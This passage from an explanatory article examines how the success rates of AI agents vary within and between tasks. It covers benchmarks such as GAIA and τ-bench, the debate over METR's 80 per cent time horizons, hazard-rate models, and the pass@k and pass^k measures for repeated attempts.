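METR's standard curve goes further and assigns every task of the same length the same chance of success, which amounts to a ρ of zero at each length. Its margins of error don't depend on that simplification, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Differences between tasks therefore widen the margins, as they should.

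### Web search and research questions

Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com used far more runs per question than METR does per task. They tested other companies' models and published their code. In October 2025 they ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 questions. They also tested eight set-ups, some with search, on 50 random questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents.

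On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and level. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, although the paper's abstract gives 0.71 as the maximum. With 64 runs, the correction for few runs would lower these figures by only about 0.01. The table shows the results for the two models with search. Its last column shows the chance that two runs on the same question have different results, calculated from the previous two columns.

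| Questions | Model | Success rate | ρ | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.56 | 15% |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 18% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 64% | 0.74 | 12% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77% | 0.50 | 18% |

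A low ρ shows that most of the variation lies within tasks, but the total variation may still be small. When a model almost always fails, its results vary little, and a few lucky successes can account for most of that variation. Mustahsan and colleagues treat GPT-4o's ρ of 0.30 on level 3 as a sign that its behaviour is unpredictable. But GPT-4o fails on these questions 93 per cent of the time, and two of its runs would agree more often than two runs of GPT-5, whose ρ is twice as high.

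The choice of questions also affects ρ. On a shared sample of 50 GAIA questions, seven models had success rates from 13 to 59 per cent, but their ρ values were all between 0.67 and 0.77. GPT-5's ρ was 0.75 on this sample and 0.50 on FRAMES.

Some of the randomness comes from outside the models being tested. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that took longer than two minutes as failed, so a slow server could make an otherwise successful run count as a failure. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers didn't check how consistently it marked them. Timeouts and inconsistent marking would both lower ρ, though the researchers expect the effect of the marking to be small.

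### Comparing models changes the balance

Wang reports that within-task noise is typically larger than between-task noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. This seems to contradict most of these figures, but they describe the results of one model.

Suppose two models each have an average of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.5, so each has a variance of 0.125 between questions and 0.125 within them. If their success rates also match on every question, subtracting one model's results from the other's cancels the between-question variance. The within-question variances add up to 0.25 because the runs are independent. All the variation in the difference is therefore within questions, compared with half of the variation in each model's own results.

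Real models are similar enough for much of this cancellation to happen. Wang compared pairs of models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and found that the standard error due to differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error due to randomness within them. Differences between questions therefore typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. On SWE-bench Verified, he compared two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint. The between-task standard error was about a sixth of the within-task one, so differences between tasks accounted for under 3 per cent of the variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the two standard errors were closer in size.

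Temperature can change whether more of the variation lies within questions or between them. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand short programs, variation within questions was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature turned some of the randomness within questions into fixed differences between them.

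Wang's results suggest a ρ of about one half for a single model. He finds that a beta distribution with α = μ and β = 1 − μ describes the success rates on different questions well. These parameters sum to 1, so ρ, which equals 1/(α + β + 1), is 0.5 whatever the average success rate. But Wang grouped models with similar scores and pooled their answers before fitting the distribution. If one model always solves a question and another never does, the pooled rate is 50 per cent, as if each model had an even chance of solving it. One half is therefore more likely to be too low for an individual model than too high.

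### Agents that repeat their tasks

More studies of agents now include repeated runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) used a small coding agent, and *AgentLens* (2026) used a mid-range one built on the model GLM-5.1. *Unsatz* (2026) tested scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds, and *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents.

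| Study | Agent | Tasks and runs | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 50 tasks, 5 runs | 0.93* |
| *Unsatz* | DeepSeek; Gemini | 80 worlds, 3 runs | 0.66; 0.69 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | Small coding agent | 128 tasks, 8 runs | 0.66* |
| *Unsatz* | GPT; Claude | 20 worlds, 3 runs | 0.45; 0.55 |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 scenarios, 5 runs | 0.25 to 0.4* |
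| *EVA-Bench* | Voice agents | Repeated scenarios | 0.27 to 0.31 |

*Calculated from the study's published figures.

Astra received full marks in all five runs on 42 of the 50 tasks, in no runs on six, and in only some runs on the other two. The small coding agent was also consistent, but mostly because it failed. It failed all eight runs on 83 of its 128 tasks, solved 10 tasks every time, and had mixed results on 35.

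GLM-5.1 passed 15 of its 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* describes the model's variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable scenarios, but those 16 are half of the total. The range for GLM-5.1's ρ is based on the assumption that its scores on those 16 centre on one half. GLM-5.1 isn't a typical case, because the testers chose it expecting it to be inconsistent enough to reveal the benchmark's variance.

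Most of these benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so a high ρ may show only that some tasks are much harder than others. METR's thirds come closest to tasks of equal nominal difficulty, since they cover only a twofold range of human times. GAIA's levels, which depend on the number of steps and tools a question needs, are a looser match. They predict GPT-5's success so weakly that ρ is about 0.74 when all three levels are pooled, almost the same as the average within levels. GPT-5's success rate therefore varies mostly between questions at the same level.

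*EVA-Bench*, which tests voice agents, removes differences between subject areas before calculating ρ, but its scenarios still vary in difficulty, partly because some involve more complex policies. Even so, ρ is low, with about 70 per cent of the variation in task completion lying within scenarios. A spoken conversation may leave more to chance than a written task, although some of the variation could also come from the model that judges the results.

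### Do stronger models vary less?

Randomness on a task is greatest when the model succeeds about half the time. As models improve, they typically go from never completing a task to sometimes completing it, and then to always completing it. The amount of within-task variation on a fixed benchmark should therefore rise and then fall.

The results from *Unsatz* fit this pattern. Its two leading agents, GPT and Claude, solved around half of their worlds and had a within-world variance of 0.125, compared with 0.054 for the weaker DeepSeek and Gemini. The leading agents varied more because more of the worlds were near the limit of their ability. However, they ran on only 20 worlds, and each repeat also changed the random noise in the data, so not all of the variation comes from the agents. Most OSWorld tasks are well within Astra's ability, and it scores 87 per cent there with little variation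 between repeats.

ρ partly allows for this, since it divides by a total variance that is also largest when the average is one half. Some evidence suggests that ρ rises with capability. Wang finds that better models' success rates cluster more at the two extremes, and GPT-5 has a higher ρ than GPT-4o on all three levels of GAIA. On FRAMES, however, GPT-5 has the lower ρ and its results also vary more from run to run.

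A cleaner comparison uses one model before and after extra training. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 business tasks in five areas, such as bookings and banking support. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised its average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the area. But given 20 attempts at a task, the two versions were about equally likely to succeed at least once. Most of the gain came from the model succeeding more consistently at tasks it could already do some of the time.

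The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of ρ for each area, assuming 20 runs per task. The estimate rises with training in all five areas, with a range of 0.34 to 0.70 before and 0.49 to 0.78 after. This is good evidence that training can make a model more consistent, at least on the kind of work it practised. Milletarì and Kundu also cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for the broader finding that gains in capability need not bring similar gains in reliability.

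Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from tests of coding agents that higher-performing models are more consistent. They mainly compare Devstral-2, which solved 63.5 per cent of tasks, with DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4 per cent. With five attempts per task, Devstral-2 succeeded at least once on 76.2 per cent of tasks and every time on 49.1 per cent. The figures for DeepSWE-preview were 52.9 and 15.5 per cent. Beta curves fitted to these results give a ρ of about 0.7 for Devstral-2 and 0.6 for DeepSWE-preview.

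The two models used different scaffolds, though. When Devstral-2 ran in DeepSWE-preview's scaffold at temperature zero, its average fell to 35.4 per cent and its chance of at least one success in five attempts was about 60 per cent, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. Devstral-2 had seemed the more consistent model in the main comparison, but with the same scaffold and almost the same average as DeepSWE-preview, it was less consistent. Changing the scaffold shifted Devstral-2's ρ by more than the gap between the two models in the main comparison.

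A fairer test of whether stronger models vary less would measure each model on tasks near its own time horizon, where the average success rate is always about one half. METR gives the thirds only for GPT-5, but it publishes the raw data behind its horizons, so other researchers could calculate them for earlier and later models. The newest models would be the hardest to include, because METR's suite has few tasks as long as their horizons.

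## What does variation between tasks do to a 67 or 80 per cent threshold?

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people an hour. One-hour tasks differ in difficulty, so a model could have an 89 per cent chance of success on one of average difficulty but succeed in only 76 per cent of its runs on one-hour tasks picked at random. The developer would then have to add the safeguards if the promise refers to a task of average difficulty, but not yet if it refers to tasks picked at random.

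### From a success curve to a horizon

The curve behind METR's time horizons can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the one-parameter model from human testing, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, plus a slope that can differ between models. Solving for t gives the horizon at any required success rate p:

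t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h for any value of the slope β. The bracket is one half when the required rate is two thirds and one quarter when it is 80 per cent, so these horizons also depend on β. A model with h = 240 minutes and β = 1.5 has a horizon of 151 minutes at two thirds and 95 minutes at 80 per cent. If β were 1, these horizons would be 120 and 60 minutes.

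In the bookmark method, a higher response probability raises the cut score, because the item is fixed and a person needs more ability to meet the stricter criterion. Here the model is fixed, so the tasks must be shorter to meet a stricter criterion.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

METR's curve does not account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. We can represent these differences by giving each task an effective length, the length of an average task that is equally hard for the model. A two-hour task that is as hard for the model as an average ten-hour task has an effective length of ten hours. We assume that the logarithm of effective length is normally distributed around the logarithm of human time with standard deviation σ. If σ = ln 5, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task five times as long, and a task one standard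 deviation easier is as hard as an average task a fifth as long.

The model now has two horizons for each required success rate. Its typical-task horizon is the task length at which it reaches that rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. Its random-task horizon is the length at which its average success rate μ over all tasks of that length reaches the required rate.

With h = 240 and β = 1.5, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on a typical 95-minute task. A 95-minute task one standard deviation harder is as hard as a typical task of nearly eight hours, and the model's chance falls to 26 per cent. On a task one standard deviation easier, the chance rises only to 98 per cent, since a rate of 80 per cent has little room to rise. Because harder tasks lower the chance more than easier tasks raise it, the average over all 95-minute tasks is just over two thirds. At this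 length, the model therefore meets an RP80 criterion if we consider typical tasks, but barely meets RP67 if we consider random ones.

A short formula gives the whole average curve, to a good approximation. An S-shaped logistic curve looks almost the same as the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and independent normal variations combine by adding their variances. The average over tasks is therefore roughly another logistic curve with the same h but a shallower slope:

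β′ = β / √(1 + 0.346β²σ²)

The constant 0.346 converts between the two kinds of curve. With β = 1.5 and σ = ln 5, the slope falls from 1.5 to 0.86. Putting each slope into the horizon formula gives these results.

| Required success rate | Typical-task horizon (minutes) | Random-task horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 605 | 1,195 |
| 50% | 240 | 240 |
| Two thirds | 151 | 108 |
| 80% | 95 | 48 |
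| 90% | 55 | 19 |

(Averaging exactly instead of using the formula gives random-task horizons of 102 minutes at two thirds and 45 at 80 per cent, so the true gaps are slightly wider.)

The 50 per cent horizon is the same for typical and random tasks. At a 67 per cent threshold, the horizon for typical tasks is 1.4 times as long as the horizon for random tasks. At 80 per cent it is twice as long, and at 90 per cent almost three times. An evaluator who reports a typical-task horizon to someone who will give the model random tasks therefore overstates what the model can do, and does so more as the threshold rises above 50 per cent.

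At success rates below 50 per cent, looking only at typical tasks understates the task length a model can handle, rather than overstating it. The model has a 20 per cent chance on a typical ten-hour task, but it averages 20 per cent over random tasks of about twenty hours, because the easy ones pull up a low average. A developer that chose a low success rate to get early warning of a dangerous capability would therefore get the warning late if its evaluators looked only at typical tasks.

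The spread in this example isn't extreme. At four hours it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.46, below the 0.6 to 0.7 that METR's thirds suggest for GPT-5.

### When the 50 per cent horizon moves too

The 50 per cent horizon does not change in this example because the difficulties are symmetrical. At a length of 240 minutes, for every task on which the model has a 26 per cent chance of success, there is another on which it has a 74 per cent chance, so the average remains 50 per cent.

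The difficulty of real tasks may have a lopsided distribution. Suppose that at each length one task in ten is impossible for the model, perhaps because it can't use some piece of software, and the rest are equally hard. The average success rate is then nine tenths of what it would be without the impossible tasks. The 50 per cent horizon falls from 240 minutes to 207, the two-thirds horizon from 151 to 119, and the 80 per cent horizon from 95 to 60. The model has no 90 per cent horizon, because its average stays just below 90 per cent even on the shortest tasks.

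So differences between tasks affect the 50 per cent horizon too, though less than the other horizons here. When the required rate is close to 100 per cent, a small group of tasks that the model can't do can determine the result. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, more than its whole suite contains, because a smaller set could miss the kind of task that the model fails in real use.

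### The dispute over METR's 80 per cent horizons

METR publishes both a 50 and an 80 per cent horizon for each model. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the 80 per cent figures were far too long. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had refitted METR's results with an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In that model, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task about 4.7 times as long, close to the factor of 5 in the worked example.

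METR's curve has no term for differences between tasks, so Moss took its horizons to describe typical tasks. Predicting success on a random task requires the random-task horizon, which Moss found to be roughly a tenth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. For the best AI models, it gave a random-task horizon of around six minutes. Moss thought this sounded short but was willing to believe it, because AI models often need a few attempts to get the context and the user's intentions right.

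Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, replied under the post that METR's method is closer to the random-task horizon. When METR fits its curve, the data for tasks of about an hour include every run at every such task, easy or hard. METR doesn't identify which tasks are of average difficulty for their length, so it can't compute a typical-task horizon. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. He explained that a statistical model with a separate term for each task's difficulty has to average over that term to give a random-task horizon, but the slope of a curve fitted directly to all the runs already reflects the differences in difficulty.

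Kwa also compared the 80 per cent horizons for the latest model in the post, which he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's horizon was about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random task, while METR's published figure was 42 minutes. If METR had been measuring typical tasks, its figure should have been near 110.

Barry had built his own Bayesian model of the same data and also calculated random-task horizons. For recent leading models, his 80 per cent horizons were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. He cautioned that his 50 per cent horizons were often somewhat longer too, partly because of how he had selected the data, and that most differences were within the margins of error.

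Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR's figures describe typical tasks. But he doubted that they describe random tasks either, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty, and suggested they might be "something else entirely". He also stood by the size of the gap, arguing that if the recorded human times are correct, the tasks really do vary that much in difficulty, and a sizeable share are as hard for models as tasks 22 times as long. The updated post still has "80% horizons are an order of magnitude off" in its title.

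### How large is the gap?

Kwa and Barry are right that METR's curve estimates the success rate on a random task. This rate is an average over tasks, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how difficult each task is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also uses an average, defining the horizon as the length at which the average success rate over tasks of that length equals the required rate.

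Anyone with METR's data can also check Moss's figure of 5 minutes. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. A curve through that point and through 80 per cent at 42 minutes predicts a success rate of about 95 per cent on five-minute tasks, whereas Moss's model predicts 80 per cent. Counting Opus 4.5's successes on tasks of about that length would show which prediction is closer.

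Nguyen and Fithian come close to doing this. They fitted a model that, like Moss's, gives each task its own difficulty, then averaged over the difficulties to get a success curve for each AI. They plotted each curve alongside a plain logistic curve and the observed success rates. For the strongest AIs, the two curves nearly coincide. If ignoring differences between tasks made the 80 per cent horizon ten times too long, they should be far apart.

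The spread that Moss reports also seems too small to produce a gap of that size by itself. In the worked example, the gap between typical and random tasks is largest when the model always succeeds on tasks with an effective length below its 50 per cent horizon and always fails on longer ones. With a spread of 4.7, the model can then do 80 per cent of tasks at a length 3.7 times shorter than that horizon. The typical-task horizon can therefore be at most 3.7 times the random-task one, but Moss's figures of 110 and 5 minutes differ by a factor of 22.

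Moss's model also lets the slope vary from task to task, which is a likely source of the rest of the gap. On a task with a very shallow slope, the predicted success rate stays near one half even when the task is short, and a few such tasks can pull the average below 80 per cent at almost any length. Barry mentioned in his reply that the average must also account for varying slopes, but neither he nor Moss worked out how much of the gap they explain.

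METR's repeated runs give another rough estimate. METR's average slope is 0.6 per doubling of human time, or 0.87 in the units used here. If the average curve has this slope and ρ is between 0.6 and 0.7 near the 50 per cent horizon, as it seems to be for GPT-5, the model with normally distributed difficulties gives a typical-task horizon at 80 per cent that is 2.6 to 3.0 times the random-task one. Moss's typical-task figure of 110 minutes is 2.6 times METR's 42. The agreement may be partly luck, because the slope is an average over many models and ρ comes from only one. But it fits Kwa's account, in which 42 minutes is roughly a random-task horizon.

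Moss's suggestion that METR's figure is "something else" is more plausible when applied to the shape of the curve. The curve has only two parameters, so success on very short and very long tasks affects the 80 per cent horizon. METR says this horizon was something of an afterthought and isn't fully independent of the 50 per cent one.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry showed how much the curve's shape can matter. A logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail these, so the curve becomes shallower to fit the failures. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every run at tasks under 15 minutes succeeded, its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. For recent models, other reasonable curves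 raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. These results suggest that METR's published 80 per cent horizons may be too short, which is the opposite of Moss's claim.

The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty at certain lengths. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, though it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. The success curve is therefore nearly flat in this range, and a small change in the measured success rate can change a horizon a lot. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 15 minutes, is in the middle of this range, while its 50 per cent horizon, about an hour, is outside it.

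The gap affects forecasts less than thresholds. Moss estimates that horizons double every 4.3 months. At that rate, a model's random-task horizon would reach its present typical-task horizon in about four months if the gap were a factor of 2, and in about 19 months if it were a factor of 22. A developer deciding whether a model may go on sale this month can't wait for that growth.

### Errors in the human times

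Errors in the recorded human times flatten the curve much as differences in difficulty do, because they also make the model's success rate seem to vary between tasks of equal length. Barry measured these errors for METR and found a standard deviation, in log time, of 0.78 for a single person's time and 1.05 for an estimated length. Averaging the times of several people reduces the first figure.

By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29 per cent of METR's tasks have estimated lengths. Barry recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest had times from people who had completed them.

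To a first approximation, the variance of these errors adds to σ² in the flattening formula. If every length in the worked example were an estimate, the total variance would rise from 2.59 to 3.69 and the slope would fall from 0.86 to 0.76. The 80 per cent random-task horizon would appear to be 39 minutes, and correcting for the errors would raise it by about a quarter, to its true value of 48 minutes.

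METR similarly guesses that 80 per cent horizons for real models should perhaps be 20 per cent longer, but finds it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50 per cent increase. Barry added more noise to the recorded times, measured how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to a data set without noise. For Opus 4.6, this raised the 80 per cent horizon by 9 per cent, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

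The 50 per cent horizon isn't always robust either. The same correction reduced Opus 4.6's by 36 per cent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The longest recorded times in a noisy data set are likely to be overestimates, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. A model whose horizon lies near that end gets credit for very long tasks that may be somewhat shorter than recorded. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, errors in the recorded times had little effect on 50 per cent horizons. Barry puts little weight on the exact corrections, because when he added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

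Errors in the recorded human times help explain why Moss and Barry got such different results. Moss treated every recorded time as exact, so his model counted timing errors as differences in difficulty. Barry separated tasks with measured times from tasks with estimated times and used only the measured ones to calculate horizons. Moss expected the gap between typical and random tasks to shrink once someone modelled the human times properly.

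Differences in difficulty and timing errors both flatten the success curve. A random-task horizon should reflect the differences in difficulty, because the model's users will meet hard tasks as well as easy ones, but it should exclude timing errors if the threshold refers to how long tasks really take. Kwa therefore expects that with perfect data, METR's 80 per cent horizons would rise to the true random-task values, which would still be below the typical-task values. But a manager who gives a model a job that she guesses would take an engineer an hour faces both timing errors and differences in difficulty. She can expect the average success rate over all the jobs she would call one-hour jobs, including those she has misjudged.

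### Can the slope reveal the cause?

To measure the differences between tasks from the slope alone, without repeating any runs, evaluators would need to know how steep the curve would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

One candidate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human time that a task contains. If a task is a long chain of steps and failing at any of them ruins the whole, this is roughly what we should expect. The success rate then halves with every additional half-life T, like the amount of a radioactive material:

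p = 2^(−t/T)

The 50 per cent horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task has a 64 per cent chance on a two-hour one. The 80 per cent horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the results were.

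In Ord's model, all tasks of the same length have the same success rate, so a ratio below 0.32 might seem to be a sign of differences between tasks. Such differences can certainly lower it. Suppose that the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. On 40-minute tasks it succeeds 63 per cent of the time in the first group and 97 per cent in the second, an average of 80 per cent. The average falls to 50 per cent at about 3 hours, so the ratio is 0.22. (This is another case in which the 50 per cent horizon moves. A typical task, with a half-life midway between 1 and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale, would have a horizon of 4 hours.)

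Other causes can produce the same ratio, though. The agent's risk of failure per minute, or hazard, might fall during a task, for instance because the early steps are the most likely to go wrong. The Weibull curve, p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), is a standard way to allow for this, where s sets the time scale and a shape κ below 1 means a falling hazard. Errors in the human times also lower the ratio.

| What is true of the tasks | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
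|---|---|
| All have the same half-life | 0.32 |
| All have the same half-life, but the human times have errors as large as those in METR's estimates | 0.24 |
| Half have a half-life of 1 hour and half have 16 hours | 0.22 |
| All have the same falling hazard (κ = 0.75) | 0.22 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is compatible with any of the last three explanations, or a combination of them. A software mistake can also contribute. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

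Ord notes in a footnote to his paper that if some tasks are inherently easier per minute than others, the hazard averaged over tasks will appear to fall even when it is constant on every task. When Weibull curves with κ below 1 later fitted METR's data, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably do decline. But the differences between tasks described in his footnote would explain the same data.

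Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80 per cent horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the whole curve exactly. The same curve is also compatible with hazards that fall or rise within each task. Collecting more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not narrow down these explanations.

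Repeated runs can separate some of them, just as they can reveal a ρ that single runs cannot. In the mixture of half-lives, the agent's success rates on three-hour tasks are about 12 and 88 per cent, so two runs at the same task both succeed 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if every three-hour task had the same 50 per cent success rate. METR's data clearly favour differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a given AI had the same success rate on all tasks of the same length, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, whereas 83 per cent actually are.

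When every AI attempt at a task fails, we can't tell from the failures alone whether the task is unusually hard for AI or takes people longer than its label suggests. We need more accurate measurements of how long people take to distinguish the two.

Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs shows how much depends on those times. Zhao combines the success curve with how often two runs at the same task both succeed to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks. Contrary to Ord's later view, Zhao finds no model for which the evidence points to a falling hazard. In METR's newer data, the estimates for nine of the ten strongest models favour a rising hazard, but when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, none of the ten estimates clearly does. The estimates also rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that difficulty varies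 as much among short tasks as among long ones. To address this, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, but METR's data do not include such runs.

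## What does the same success rate mean when a model can try again?

Average success rates and time horizons describe single runs, but people can often run a model again. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function and keep one that works. A shop that uses a model to handle the same kind of refund every day needs it to succeed every time. Randomness within a task helps the programmer and hurts the shop, so two models with the same average success rate can be useful for different things.

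### At least one success, or all of them

Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. One run at task i fails with probability 1 − p_i, so k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k runs succeed, again averaged over tasks:

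pass^k = mean of p_i^k

With one run, pass@k and pass^k both equal μ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and credited a 2019 paper with the idea. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company cares more about consistency than about finding one good answer.

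The table compares three models that each have a μ of 0.67. Model A has a 0.67 success rate on every task. Model B always succeeds on two thirds of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The third model's per-task success rates follow a beta distribution, the kind Wang fitted to real results, with α = 0.67 and β = 0.33, which gives a ρ of 0.5.

| Model | ρ | One run | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
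|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.67 | above 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Mixed model | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Model A's figures come straight from the formulas, as 1 − 0.33¹⁰ and 0.67¹⁰. For the mixed model, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the average of p_i^k over a beta distribution as B(α + k, β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For ten runs this reduces to a product of ten fractions:

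pass^10 = 0.67/1 × 1.67/2 × 2.67/3 × … × 9.67/10 = 0.34

Each fraction is the chance that the next run succeeds if all the earlier ones did. It starts at 67 per cent and rises to 84 per cent after one success, because a task the model has just completed is probably one of its easier ones. Putting 0.33 in place of 0.67 gives the chance of ten failures:

0.33/1 × 1.33/2 × 2.33/3 × … × 9.33/10 = 0.08

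The mixed model's pass@10 is 0.92. After one failure on a task, its chance of success on the next run is 34 per cent, and after nine failures it is 7 per cent. Model A's chance is still 67 per cent after nine failures, and model B's is zero after one.

### Results from real models

Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2 per cent with 100. With a 28.8 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved about 97 per cent within ten attempts. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved in 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent of attempts. In 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two but have only a 39 per cent chance of solving the third.

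On the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of its runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was just under 25 per cent. Pass^8 would have been 2 per cent if every task had the same success rate, and 61 per cent if each task always succeeded or always failed. The observed figure fits a beta distribution of success rates across tasks with a ρ of about 0.4, where ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. Much of the randomness within tasks may have come from the simulated customer, which was another language model run at a temperature of 1. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.

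These measures are easy to miscalculate in two ways. Putting the average rate μ into the formula treats every model as model A. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes that this overestimates pass@k, and it underestimates pass^k for the same reason. When there are few runs, putting each task's observed rate into the formula underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, because some tasks will succeed or fail on every run by luck.

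The standard estimator avoids both errors by counting combinations of runs. If a model succeeds in four of eight runs at a task, those runs form 28 pairs, six of which contain only failures. The pass@2 estimate is therefore 22/28, or 0.79, whereas putting the observed rate of one half into the formula gives 0.75. The estimator needs at least k runs per task, so it can't estimate pass@100 directly from eight runs.

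### How far extra attempts go

On a single task with a success rate above zero, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance across tasks falls much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked both patterns on 128 mathematics problems and attributed the slower decline to a small group of problems with very low success rates. The easy problems are solved within a few attempts, so the remaining failures increasingly come from the hardest ones.

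The mixed model still has no success on 7.8 per cent of tasks after 10 attempts, 1.7 per cent after 100 and 0.4 per cent after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unsolved tasks by a factor of four to five. Model A's share is already below 0.002 per cent after 10 attempts.

Some tasks may be impossible for a model however often it tries. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) allows for this by combining a beta distribution with a group of tasks whose success rate is exactly zero, so pass@k levels off below 1. In published results, Meta's Llama-3-70B attempted each of 140 competitive programming problems 10,000 times and never solved 87 of them. Its true success rates on those 87 could be tiny rather than zero, but the difference hardly matters to anyone limited to 10,000 attempts.

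Forecasting the results of many attempts from a few runs is risky. Suppose a model fails all eight runs on 40 per cent of the tasks. If every task has the same success rate, the share still unsolved after 80 runs will be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 per cent. If the unsolved tasks are impossible, it will still be 40 per cent. Counting the successes on each task narrows this range, but usually not to a single value. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, in general, n runs per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks there are. For Llama-3-70B on a set of mathematics problems, 16 runs per task left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600.

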